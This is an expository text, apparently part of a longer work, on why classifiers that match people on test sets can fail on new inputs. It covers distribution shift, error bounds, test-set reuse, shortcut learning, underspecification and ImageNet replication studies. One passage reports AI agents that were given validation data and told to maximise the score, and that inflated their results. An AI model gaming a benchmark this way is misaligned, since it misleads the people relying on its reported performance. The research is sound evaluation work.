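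Label shift can make a threshold too low or too high even if each post keeps the same score. Suppose the scores were accurate probabilities in the test, so that three out of four posts with a score of 0.75 were violating, which is odds of 3 to 1. At the test's prevalence of 10%, the odds for a post picked at random are 1 to 9, so a score of 0.75 multiplies the odds by 27. At a prevalence of one in 1,000, the starting odds are 1 to 999, and multiplying them by 27 gives a probability of 2.6%. To flag only posts that are at least 75% likely to be violating, the company would have to raise the threshold from 0.75 to about 0.997.

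### Can theory limit the damage?

If the company could measure how different its live posts are from its test posts, it might hope to work out how much accuracy it could lose. The best-known result of this kind comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a classifier h that chooses between two categories,

ε_live(h) ≤ ε_test(h) + ½d + λ

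| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ε_live(h) | The share of live inputs on which h is wrong |
| ε_test(h) | The share of the test distribution on which h is wrong |
| ½d | The most that the rate of disagreement between any two classifiers of the same family can change between the test distribution and the live inputs |
| λ | The lowest sum of the two error rates, on the test distribution and on live inputs, that any one classifier of the family can reach |

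A family here means all the classifiers that one formula can produce with different adjustable values.

The proof compares h with the ideal classifier, the one that reaches λ. Wherever h is wrong on a live input, either the ideal classifier is wrong too or the two disagree. So the live error of h is at most the ideal classifier's live error plus the rate at which the two disagree on live inputs. That rate is at most ½d higher than on the test distribution, where it is at most the sum of their test errors, because two classifiers can disagree only where at least one is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

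Suppose meme posts grow from 5% to 30% of all posts. A flexible enough family contains two classifiers that agree on every familiar post and disagree on every meme post. Their disagreement rises by 25 points, the most possible, so ½d is 0.25. If some classifier in the family is perfect on both populations, λ is 0, and the error of the company's classifier is at most 5.5% + 25% = 30.5%. The bound holds, since the true error is 15.6%. But it guarantees an accuracy of only 69.5%, which doesn't help the company choose between the classifier and a reviewer whose accuracy is 91.0%.

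Even this required knowledge the company wouldn't have. Estimating λ takes correct labels for live inputs, and with enough of those the company could just count the classifier's mistakes. Finding d means searching over every pair of classifiers in the family, which Ben-David and colleagues call computationally intractable even for simple linear classifiers. They instead trained a classifier to tell the two populations apart. This can underestimate d, and a guarantee needs a figure that is certain not to be too low.

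Estimating d from samples adds another term to the bound, and this term grows with the flexibility of the family. Ben-David and colleagues had at most 6,000 unlabelled Amazon reviews for each type of product, and their linear classifier used 1,600 words and phrases. With these numbers, their formula gives a sampling term of about 9, on a scale where 1 means that every answer is wrong. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take nearly 100 million reviews for each type of product.

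They wrote that they had far too little data for meaningful numbers, and used the theory to see which populations a classifier could be moved between. This worked fairly well: the more a product type differed from clothing, the worse classifiers trained on its reviews did on clothing reviews. For books and DVDs, though, the estimated distance alone was well above 1/2, the error rate of a coin toss.

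Later work has improved on this only under further assumptions. Of the 25 published bounds that Breitholtz and Johansson list, 22 contain a term that nobody can estimate without labels for the new inputs, and none was fully calculated in the paper that proposed it. Breitholtz and Johansson calculated four bounds for neural networks that classified pictures of digits and X-rays. All four exceeded 100% error until the researchers used part of the training data to tighten them, after which some became informative. The tasks were favourable because p(y | x) was known to stay the same.

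Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, get usable error bounds by training one other classifier, the critic. It is trained to agree with the first classifier on the test distribution and to disagree with it as much as possible on unlabelled live inputs. They add the rise in disagreement from test to live inputs to the error measured on the test set. With 10,000 inputs from each population, the allowance for sampling error is only about 2.7 percentage points.

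The bound holds if the true labels differ from the classifier's answers no more damagingly than the critic's answers do. This was almost always true across many collections of images, even when accuracy fell by as much as 70%. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) stresses that the bound's accuracy depends on how well the disagreement is estimated. Concept shift could also break the bound. Suppose the company bans a slogan that appeared in the test posts. The critic has already learned to agree with the classifier about that slogan, and the unlabelled posts don't reflect the new rule. Rosenfeld and Garg accept that some assumption is unavoidable, because error under shift can't be bounded without one.

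### Using one test set many times

The guarantee at the beginning also holds only if the company chose its classifier before seeing the test posts. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* notes that developers who keep adjusting a model to its test scores seem to lose this guarantee.

Testing many versions is less of a problem if the company designs them all before testing any. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) finds little cause for concern in this case when the test set has at least 10,000 items. If the company tests 1,000 versions on 10,000 items, Hoeffding's inequality puts all their scores within about 2.3 points of their true values, with 95% confidence.

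Test scores can become inflated when each new version of a classifier depends on earlier scores. Somebody could repeatedly submit random answers, keep the sets that scored above 50%, and combine them by majority vote on each post. The combined answers would do well on this test but no better than chance on any other. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) gives the inflation from such an attack as at least on the order of √(i/N) after i attempts on N items. For 100 attempts on 10,000 posts, √(100/10,000) is 0.1, or ten percentage points, up to a constant factor.

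Contests on the website Kaggle show how much ordinary developers overfit when they aren't trying to cheat. Kaggle normally divides each test set at random into a public part and a private part. Entrants see their public score after each submission and their private score only when the contest is over. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests.

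They found little overfitting. In the contest with the most submissions (35,247), public and private accuracy were nearly the same, even for the top tenth of entries. In another contest (24,532 submissions), the public scores of the top tenth were about one point too high. The gaps were often larger than chance would explain, so there may have been some overfitting, but it was too small to change which entries were good.

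Among the 34 contests scored on accuracy, five had clearly larger gaps. Four of these had test sets that were very small, or effectively so. In one, the public part of the test set had only 90 examples, and in another, the test set's roughly 4,000 brain recordings came from just seven people. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum of 10,000 examples, which the company's test just meets.

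*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) studied programs that try many settings of a model and keep the one with the best validation score. In about 60% of runs, it found no sign that the search had overfit the validation data. A moderation classifier has somewhat less protection than many of the models in such studies because it has only two categories, "violating" and "harmless", and overfitting through repeated use of the same data is harder when there are more categories.

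It also matters whether developers can see the test data. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, studied AI agents that wrote, trained and revised models on their own. Some agents learned only whether each new model had beaten their previous best, and they did at least as well as agents that saw exact scores. These yes-or-no answers carry so little information that they limit how far the final score can be from the truth. With 5,000 validation items, 50 attempts and seven improvements, it is within 4.7 points with 95% confidence. Other agents had the validation data itself and were told to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, their validation result was more than 10% better than their result on data they had never seen. Kaggle entrants never saw the labels, so their results offer little reassurance to a company that lets developers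 or agents read the test posts.

Recht and colleagues reached a similar view of reuse after building new test sets for two old image collections. Scores fell by more than chance could explain, but they fell less for the newest models, whose developers had had the most opportunity to tune them to the old test. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute most of the drop to small differences between the old and new pictures. The largest gap in the Kaggle contests also came from a difference in the data rather than from reuse. It occurred in a robotics contest whose organisers confirmed that the public and private parts of the test set came from different populations. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that distribution shift may be a more pressing problem than using a test set too often.

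## Why can a classifier agree with people on the test and disagree with them elsewhere?

In the meme example, the classifier judged familiar posts slightly better than the reviewer did and the new posts much worse. This can happen because a test score measures only how many answers are right, not how they were reached. A classifier and a person can score nearly the same while using quite different features of the input, and their answers diverge once those features no longer occur together.

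Suppose an agency must choose between two classifiers to sort photographs of cows and camels. The background classifier answers "cow" when it detects grass and "camel" when it detects sand, and is right on 97% of the test photographs. The shape classifier uses the animal's outline. It is right on 94% of photographs and people are right on 95%, wherever the photographs come from. All the reference labels are correct, so raters' mistakes don't affect these figures.

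| | Test photographs | Photographs from a new site |
|---|---|---|
| Background classifier | 97% | 60% |
| Shape classifier | 94% | 94% |
| People | 95% | 95% |

If the agency wants a classifier that beats people, it will choose the background classifier. At the new site, many cows stand on a beach and many camels graze in green fields, so the background matches the label only 60% of the time and the classifier's accuracy falls to 60%.

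The test did contain some evidence against the background classifier. In 300 of the 10,000 test photographs, the background doesn't fit the label, and the background classifier gets all 300 wrong. If the shape classifier's errors are unrelated to the background, it gets 282 of those 300 right. But it also makes 582 errors on the other 9,700 photographs, where the background classifier makes none, so the shape classifier has the lower overall score.

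The agency has better reason to trust the people's score than the classifier's, even though both come from the same test. People had recognised cows in barns, on roads and in picture books long before the test, but the test is the agency's only evidence that the background classifier can recognise cows.

### Shortcuts

The grass is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training and test data but not reliably elsewhere. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue that many classifier failures that seem unrelated come from such features. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but it did no better than guessing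 when position no longer predicted the shape.

At least three rules would have passed the original test: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. More test pictures with the same layout could not have shown that the network was using position. Unlike overfitting, a shortcut doesn't lower accuracy on held-out examples, so an ordinary test can't reveal it.

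Training rewards any feature that separates the categories, whether or not the developers meant the network to use it. With the most common training formula, a network tends to stop learning once it has found a simple one. The network's design also affects which features it learns. A convolutional network looks for the same patterns everywhere in a picture, so it could not easily have used position to tell stars from moons.

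Text contains shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe how BERT, a widely used language model, seemed to have learned to pick out the correct line of argument in written text. But it could get many of the answers right just from the presence of words such as "not", and its performance fell to chance once researchers removed these clues from the data.

A moderation classifier could learn a similar shortcut from words that name a group of people. In a hypothetical test of 10,000 posts, 100 contain the word "gay", and 80 of those are abusive. A classifier that flags every post with the word makes only 20 mistakes on them, which lowers its accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. Then a support group joins the site. Of the next 10,000 posts, 1,000 contain the word and only 50 of those are abusive, so the same shortcut produces 950 mistakes and lowers accuracy by 9.5 points. The company then removes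 harmless posts mostly from the people its rules against abuse should protect.

Deleting the word from the training posts might not solve this, because other words can carry the same information. Amazon developed a hiring tool that favoured men. Geirhos and colleagues report that removing applicants' names didn't help, because the tool could infer gender from the names of women's colleges.

### X-rays that revealed the hospital

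Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured a shortcut in detail in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They rebuilt CheXNet, a classifier that had beaten the average of four radiologists at detecting pneumonia, according to *Deep learning-based classification for lung opacities in chest x-ray radiographs*. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The reference labels came from radiologists' written reports.

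One pneumonia classifier was trained on X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai together. On held-out patients from those two institutions, its ROC AUC (how often it scores an X-ray with pneumonia above one without) was 0.931. On X-rays from Indiana, it was 0.815. It was also much lower when measured within each of the original institutions separately, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

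The pooled score was higher because the hospital was a strong clue. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% of those from the NIH. In the pooled test set, roughly 92% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of those without it came from the NIH. Suppose a program ranks X-rays only by institution, with Mount Sinai above the NIH. Of all pairs of one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, it orders 0.92 × 0.80, or about 73%, correctly. In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same institution, so they tie. Ties count as half right, which brings the ROC AUC to about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule.

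A network trained to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right, but most regions of an X-ray were enough by themselves to identify the hospital.

To check whether the pneumonia classifier used this information, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each institution. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changed only how the cases were split between the institutions.

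| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | ROC AUC, same two institutions | ROC AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The better the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the classifier did on the ordinary test, but its score at Indiana didn't rise and may have fallen. When the hospitals had equal rates of the diagnosis, the two scores were almost the same. This is strong evidence that the classifier used the hospital as a shortcut, because the experiment changed little else.

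The Indiana figures are imprecise, since only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. The classifiers trained at a single institution also performed fairly well in Indiana. The NIH classifier scored 0.725 there and 0.750 at its own institution, while the Mount Sinai classifier scored 0.756 and 0.802. Neither drop was statistically significant, but with so few pneumonia cases the study could easily have missed a real drop.

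Testing at a single hospital doesn't rule out such shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department every time, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers discovered only after looking through the images that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours. Groh notes that software for explaining a classifier's answers is often poor at revealing shortcuts nobody already suspected.

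A classifier that relies on some shortcuts would pass a test even at a new hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a classifier could learn to detect the tube instead. It would work wherever doctors use tubes, but it could miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

### When the test can't tell classifiers apart

In the cow example, the background classifier scored higher on the test. If the background had fitted only 94% of the test photographs, the two classifiers would have tied, and the agency would have had no basis for choosing between them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) show in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that similar ties are common. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many classifiers that do equally well on held-out data but differ in ways that matter elsewhere.

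Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same ImageNet photographs with the same program. The copies differed only in their random seed, a number that determines details such as the network's starting values. The researchers also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier that had first trained on 300 million other images. They then tested all the copies on ordinary held-out photographs, distorted versions of those photographs, and ObjectNet, a collection that shows everyday objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy and the standard deviation between copies, in percentage points.

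| Pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

On pixelated photographs, the ResNet-50 copies varied about 24 times as much as on ordinary ones, and two copies with nearly the same test score could easily differ by five points. Choosing the copy with the best test score wouldn't have helped much, because that score hardly predicted which copies did better on distorted photographs. On ObjectNet, the copies varied only two to five times as much as on ordinary photographs, and for BiT the test score had some predictive value.

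D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in a system designed for real use, which detects eye disease in diabetic patients. Ten versions that differed only in the random seed of the last stage of training varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the versions gave scores that matched the actual risk of disease about equally well on each of the four familiar cameras, but on the fifth, one version's scores matched it better than the other's. A clinic that chose its threshold using images from the familiar cameras would get different results from the two versions on the new one.

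In a study of text models, researchers trained BERT five times from scratch and adapted each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The ratings of all 100 versions correlated with people's to about the same degree (0.87 to 0.90). The researchers then had the versions compare sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking". A version that doesn't associate doctors with either sex should give both pairs the same rating on average. How strongly the versions associated professions with men or women varied substantially with the random seed, although they had scored almost the same on the ordinary test.

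In the pooled X-ray data, a classifier that ignored the hospital would have had a lower test score, so choosing by test score would favour the shortcut every time. With underspecification, by contrast, a classifier that uses the intended features may do just as well on the test as one that doesn't, so which one the company gets is partly luck.

### Do classifiers and people make the same mistakes?

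If a classifier and a person go by the same features, they should find the same inputs difficult. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure this with error consistency. They record whether each answer was right or wrong and apply Cohen's kappa to these records. The observed agreement is then the share of inputs on which both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the agreement to expect by chance is

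p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

In the cow example, people make 500 mistakes on the 10,000 test photographs, mostly on blurred ones. The background classifier makes 300, all on animals in unusual places. If unusual places have nothing to do with blur, people and the background classifier will share about 15 mistakes. The shape classifier makes 600 mistakes. Suppose it shares 350 of them with people.

| | Background classifier and people | Shape classifier and people |
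|---|---|---|
| Both right | 9,215 | 9,250 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 350 |
| Observed agreement | 92.3% | 96.0% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 92.3% | 89.6% |
| Error consistency | 0 | 0.62 |

The observed agreement is above 90% in both cases, but error consistency shows that only the shape classifier tends to fail where people fail. Error consistency near zero is good evidence that two judges work differently, but a high value doesn't prove that they work in the same way, since different methods can produce the same errors.

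In one experiment, Geirhos and colleagues showed ten people pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from 16 categories. The average error consistency was 0.331 between two people, but only 0.068 between ResNet-50 and a person, which is barely above chance. It was 0.711 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the visual system of primates. Another comparison used ordinary ImageNet photographs and only two people. People and networks were both right about 96% of the time, but the networks with the best ImageNet scores had the least human-like errors.

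A larger study a year later, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), compared 52 classifiers with 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes, and rotated or noisy photographs. The best classifiers now matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the sets, though people had only a fifth of a second to look at each picture. The classifiers still made their mistakes on different pictures than people did.

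Most of the classifiers resembled each other, probably because they had learned from the same photographs. On pictures repainted in the style of artworks, ResNet-50 had an error consistency of 0.56 with VGG-16, a network of a different design trained on the same data. Its error consistency with another ResNet-50, trained on repainted pictures, was only 0.09. The difference was much smaller on silhouettes (0.71 and 0.67). A company that checks its classifier against a second one trained on the same posts may therefore get little independent confirmation.

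Error consistency ignores which wrong answer each classifier gives, so this finding need not conflict with the differences D'Amour and colleagues found between copies of one network. If one classifier mistakes a chair for a drum and another mistakes it for a ladder, error consistency treats the two mistakes as the same. Networks can also share large shortcuts and differ in smaller ones.

A classifier that makes different errors from people can be a useful second opinion, because it gets some cases right that they get wrong. But a company that replaces its reviewers with such a classifier will get mistakes the reviewers wouldn't have made, and its experience with the reviewers won't help it predict when these will occur.

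Newer systems, which take in both pictures and text, still differ from people in some of these ways. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) compared people and models on six chart-reading tests. Across questions, every model's success correlated with people's far less than people's own consistency would allow. GPT-4V, a 2023 model from OpenAI, came closest.

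*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) tracked several types of error in models' descriptions of scenes. Only one type remained significant in the newer models, and it suggests that they sometimes rely on different parts of a picture than people do. This type also contributed least to the differences between the models' descriptions and people's, so a test that compares only descriptions could easily miss it.

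Current models' mistakes are also far from random. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4, three times each on 300 pictures. Each correct answer was a sequence of eight colours. The kappa between runs of the same model ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. When two runs both failed on a picture, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model. These figures don't compare the models with people, but they suggest that taking the majority answer from several runs of a model would leave many of its errors in place.

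### Does more training data solve the problem?

If a classifier has seen cows on grass, beaches, roads and snow, grass should be a poor clue and the animal's shape a better one. Larger and more varied training data should weaken many shortcuts, and some of the evidence supports this. BiT, trained on 300 million extra images, was more accurate than ResNet-50 on every kind of picture in the table, although its copies varied even more than ResNet-50's when the contrast changed. In the 2021 comparison with people, the size of the training set affected accuracy on altered pictures more than any advance in network design.

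| Classifier | Training images | Accuracy on altered pictures | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | about 1 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| SWSL (larger version) | 940 million | 69.8% | 0.237 |

However, more training data didn't reliably make classifiers' errors more like people's. Noisy Student was the most accurate of the 52 classifiers and much more accurate than people, but ResNet-50's errors were more like people's. More accurate classifiers made more human-like errors on only five of the 17 sets, including sketches and silhouettes. On those five, the classifiers with the most training data came closest to people.

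CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on pictures paired with text from the web, made the most human-like errors. The amount of training data can't fully explain this, since Noisy Student had nearly as much. Better labels don't seem to explain it either. When Geirhos and colleagues relabelled the ImageNet photographs with CLIP and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, it did no better on altered pictures than an ordinary ResNet-50.

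Part of the improvement may also come from the classifier having seen similar pictures in training. A collection of 400 million pictures from the web probably includes many greyscale and low-contrast ones, so a test with such pictures may no longer show how the classifier handles unfamiliar inputs. The improvement is still useful to a company whose live inputs resemble pictures in the collection, but it gives less reason to expect good results on new material, such as a meme that appears next month.

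The X-ray study shows that varied training data can both help and mislead. The version trained on two institutions scored higher in Indiana than either version trained on one, although with so few cases of pneumonia this could be luck. But the two institutions had very different pneumonia rates, so combining their data also let the classifier use the hospital as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. This shortcut was useless when the rates were equal.

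More data helps only if it breaks the link between the shortcut and the label. A million more photographs from the agency's first site would leave the background classifier three points ahead of the shape classifier. If instead a share s of the test photographs came from the second site, the background classifier would score 97 − 37s percent, which falls below the shape classifier's 94% once s exceeds about 8%.

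## How much accuracy do image classifiers lose on new pictures, compared with people?

The cows and camels example was invented, and its new site was designed to make one of the classifiers fail. Researchers have also measured how much accuracy real classifiers lose on new pictures. The losses vary widely, but they occur even when the new pictures come from the same source as the old ones and show the same kinds of objects. In an experiment that tested people on both sets, they were almost as accurate on the new pictures as on the old ones.

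### A second ImageNet test

Recht and colleagues tried to build a second ImageNet test as similar as possible to the first. They copied the procedure that produced ImageNet's validation set, the photographs most researchers use for testing. They searched Flickr, the photo-sharing site ImageNet's makers had used, for pictures uploaded in the same period as the originals. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw 48 candidates for one category at a time and selected those that belonged to it.

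At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. Recht and colleagues mixed old photographs into the grids to measure selection frequencies for those too. For each of the 1,000 categories, they drew ten new pictures with frequencies similar to those of the old ones, and removed wrong pictures by hand. They called the resulting dataset ImageNetV2.

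Nearly every classifier lost between 10 and 14 points of first-guess accuracy. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a famous network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. A straight line fits the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A classifier with 80% on the old photographs would thus get about 68.6% on the new ones.

Recht and colleagues then made two more test sets from the same candidates, using pictures that more workers had selected.

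| How they chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies similar to the old photographs' | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Any picture with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

On the easiest pictures, the classifiers matched or slightly exceeded their old scores. Recht and colleagues had checked the labels in all three sets, so a tester could move a classifier's score by 14 points using only pictures that look correctly labeled. That is about as large as the range of scores among nearly all the networks they tested, from the first successors of AlexNet to the best of 2018.

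The old photographs had an average frequency of 0.71, so by this measure even the hardest of the new sets was no harder than the original. But each frequency is a rough measurement based on about ten workers, so some Flickr candidates will have reached 0.7 by luck, and many candidates were poor matches for their category. The new pictures may therefore be somewhat less clear than their frequencies suggest, which could account for part of the drop in accuracy.

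### Five people take both tests

If the new photographs are harder for everyone, people should lose accuracy on them too. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tested this over about a year in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. Many ImageNet photographs have several correct labels, so three of the researchers first marked 182,597 different answers that 72 classifiers had given on about 40,000 old and new photographs as right or wrong. An answer counted as correct if it named any ImageNet category present in the picture.

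Five people practised on 3,000 other photographs from the old set, with feedback on their answers, and wrote a guide to 431 of the categories. They then labelled 1,000 old and 1,000 new photographs in random order, and could look at 100 example pictures for each category as they worked. Afterwards the researchers mixed the people's answers with the classifiers' and checked them all in the same way.

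| | Old photographs | New photographs | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% | 5.3 |
| FixRes | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 0.8 |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 0.8 |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | −0.5 |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 0.9 |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 0.7 |

(Because of rounding, some losses differ by 0.1 from the gap between the scores shown.) FixRes, the best classifier in the study, had trained on a billion Instagram pictures. Its error rate more than doubled on the new pictures, from 4.5% to 10.4%, while Person E's rose from 2.7% to 3.5%. Accepting several labels roughly halved the classifiers' losses, so much of the original drop came from scoring against a single label. The remaining loss can't come from generally harder pictures or worse labels, because these would have lowered people's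 scores too.

All five people were authors of the study. A, B and C had seen the test photographs and their labels during the first review, then waited six months before training for the test. D and E had never seen the photographs, and their losses were just as small. With only 1,000 photographs of each kind, any one person's loss is uncertain by almost two points either way, but a loss of five to eight points for all five is very unlikely.

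The participants were also not typical, taking a median of 26 seconds per photograph and up to 40 minutes on a difficult one, longer than any moderator could spend. Still, the classifiers did worse even without the slow cases. On new photographs that typically took people no more than a minute, the five people were right on 97.5% to 99.7%, and FixRes on 92.3%.

Most of the people's mistakes involved animals. All five people got the same ten photographs wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. On photographs of objects, such as cups and nails, people scored between 96.7% and 99.8% on the new set, while FixRes fell from 95.0% to 89.1%. A classifier can therefore look equal to people on a single ImageNet score mainly because it is good at identifying dog breeds.

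### Larger changes and effective robustness

ImageNetV2's pictures differ slightly from ImageNet's, and ObjectNet's differ much more. The copies of ResNet-50 that D'Amour and colleagues trained averaged only 25.9% accuracy on ObjectNet. But a classifier can score low on new pictures either because it is weak in general or because it copes badly with the change.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate the two by asking how well a classifier does compared with ordinary classifiers of the same standard accuracy. They call the difference effective robustness:

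ρ(f) = acc_new(f) − β(acc_old(f))

Here acc_old and acc_new are the accuracies of classifier f on the ordinary and the new pictures, and β gives the expected accuracy on the new pictures for a standard classifier that matches f on the ordinary ones. They found β by fitting a curve to the accuracies of classifiers trained on ImageNet with no special measures against shift.

The line for ImageNetV2 can serve as a rough β. Suppose one classifier scores 80% on the old photographs and 72% on the new ones. An ordinary classifier with the same old score would get 68.6% on the new photographs, so the first classifier's effective robustness is 3.4 points. A second classifier scores 85% on the old photographs and 73% on the new ones. It does better than the first on the new photographs, but an ordinary classifier with 85% on the old ones would get 74.2%, so the second classifier's effective robustness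 is about −1.2 points.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 classifiers under 213 conditions. They found that most techniques for making classifiers robust, including those that helped with artificially blurred or noisy pictures, had no effect on robustness to natural shifts. Only training on more varied data helped across several natural shifts, and it didn't do so reliably. Among accurate classifiers, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, and one trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5. Another, trained on 300 million pictures, had slightly negative effective robustness.

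High effective robustness isn't always useful. Taori and colleagues also tested classifiers on sets of neighbouring video frames and counted the worst answer in each set. Networks trained to resist deliberate tampering with their inputs had 6.7 points of effective robustness on one such collection, but their accuracy was on average 8.5 points lower than the same networks had without this training. Their accuracy dropped little from frame to frame partly because it was lower to begin with. A company therefore needs to know a classifier's accuracy on new pictures as well as the size of the drop.

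### Wrong labels in hard test sets

People who build hard tests often collect pictures that existing classifiers get wrong. ImageNet-A, for instance, contains pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassified. This method also selects easy pictures with wrong labels, because a classifier's correct answer doesn't match the label.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured how often this happens, using the ImageNet relabelling by Volkov and colleagues. All 66 of the classifiers in the main group were wrong on 1,892 of the 50,000 photographs. Of those with a settled new label, 61% had a wrong original label, compared with 11.1% of all photographs. The two figures are connected by

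θ = πc / f

where π is the share of wrong labels in the whole collection, f the share of pictures that pass the filter, c the share of wrongly labelled pictures that pass it, and θ the share of wrong labels among the pictures that remain. With θ = 61%, π = 11.1% and f = 3.8%, c is about 21%. Only about 1.7% of correctly labelled pictures pass the same filter, so it keeps a wrongly labelled picture about twelve times as readily as a correctly labelled one.

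Other pictures that every classifier missed showed several objects, and a classifier may have named one that wasn't the official answer. Only 11% were correctly labelled photographs of a single kind of object that no classifier recognised, which is what the maker of a hard test wants. On ImageNetV2, the share of wrong labels among pictures that all 66 classifiers missed was even higher, at 67%. These wrong labels don't invalidate the comparison with people, because Shankar and colleagues had checked each answer individually and used random samples rather than pictures chosen because classifiers had failed on them.

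Wrong labels can also change a finding about robustness. ImageNet-Hard consists of pictures that CLIP got wrong no matter how earlier researchers cropped them. On this test, 22 models of CLIP's type had an effective robustness of −3.7 points with the original labels and +2.1 points with corrected ones. But two other AI models made most of the corrections outside the ImageNet photographs. On the half of the test that people had relabelled, effective robustness rose from −12.5 to −8.4 points but stayed negative.

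Some pictures are hard for classifiers even when the labels are correct. Guo took the ImageNet photographs that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers missed and tested 36 other classifiers on them. Their accuracy was 22% on all of these photographs and 44% on the 444 that showed only the labelled category, according to two relabellings. The same procedure on ImageNetV2 gave 23% and 45%. Wrong labels and extra objects therefore explain part of the apparent failure, but these classifiers still got more than half of the verified pictures wrong.

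One person checked the labels of 200 ImageNet-A pictures without seeing any model's answers. They judged 10% of the 140 labels they could decide on to be wrong, about the same share as in ImageNet as a whole. They couldn't decide on the other 60, so the true share among the 200 could be anywhere from 7% to 37%. After the pictures had been filtered to keep those a model got wrong, people chose clear ones of single objects, which probably removed many labeling errors. The filtering seems to have produced a hard test without adding many wrong labels.

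A different problem with ObjectNet is that a label can be correct even if nobody can recognise the object, because the labels come from how its makers took the photographs. Taori and colleagues cite an earlier critic who found possible faults in the labels but still found a substantial drop in accuracy after allowing for them.

### Do newer multimodal models close the gap?

Multimodal models take in pictures and text and answer in words, so testers must decide how to turn those answers into categories. Kisel and colleagues compared several methods on their relabelled ImageNet photographs. LLaVA-OneVision, an openly available model, scored 52.8% when it had to copy a name from the list of 1,000 categories, and 70.6% when it could name the object freely and a program matched its answer to the nearest category. GPT-4o did better with the list, scoring 81.3% against 77.6% with free naming.

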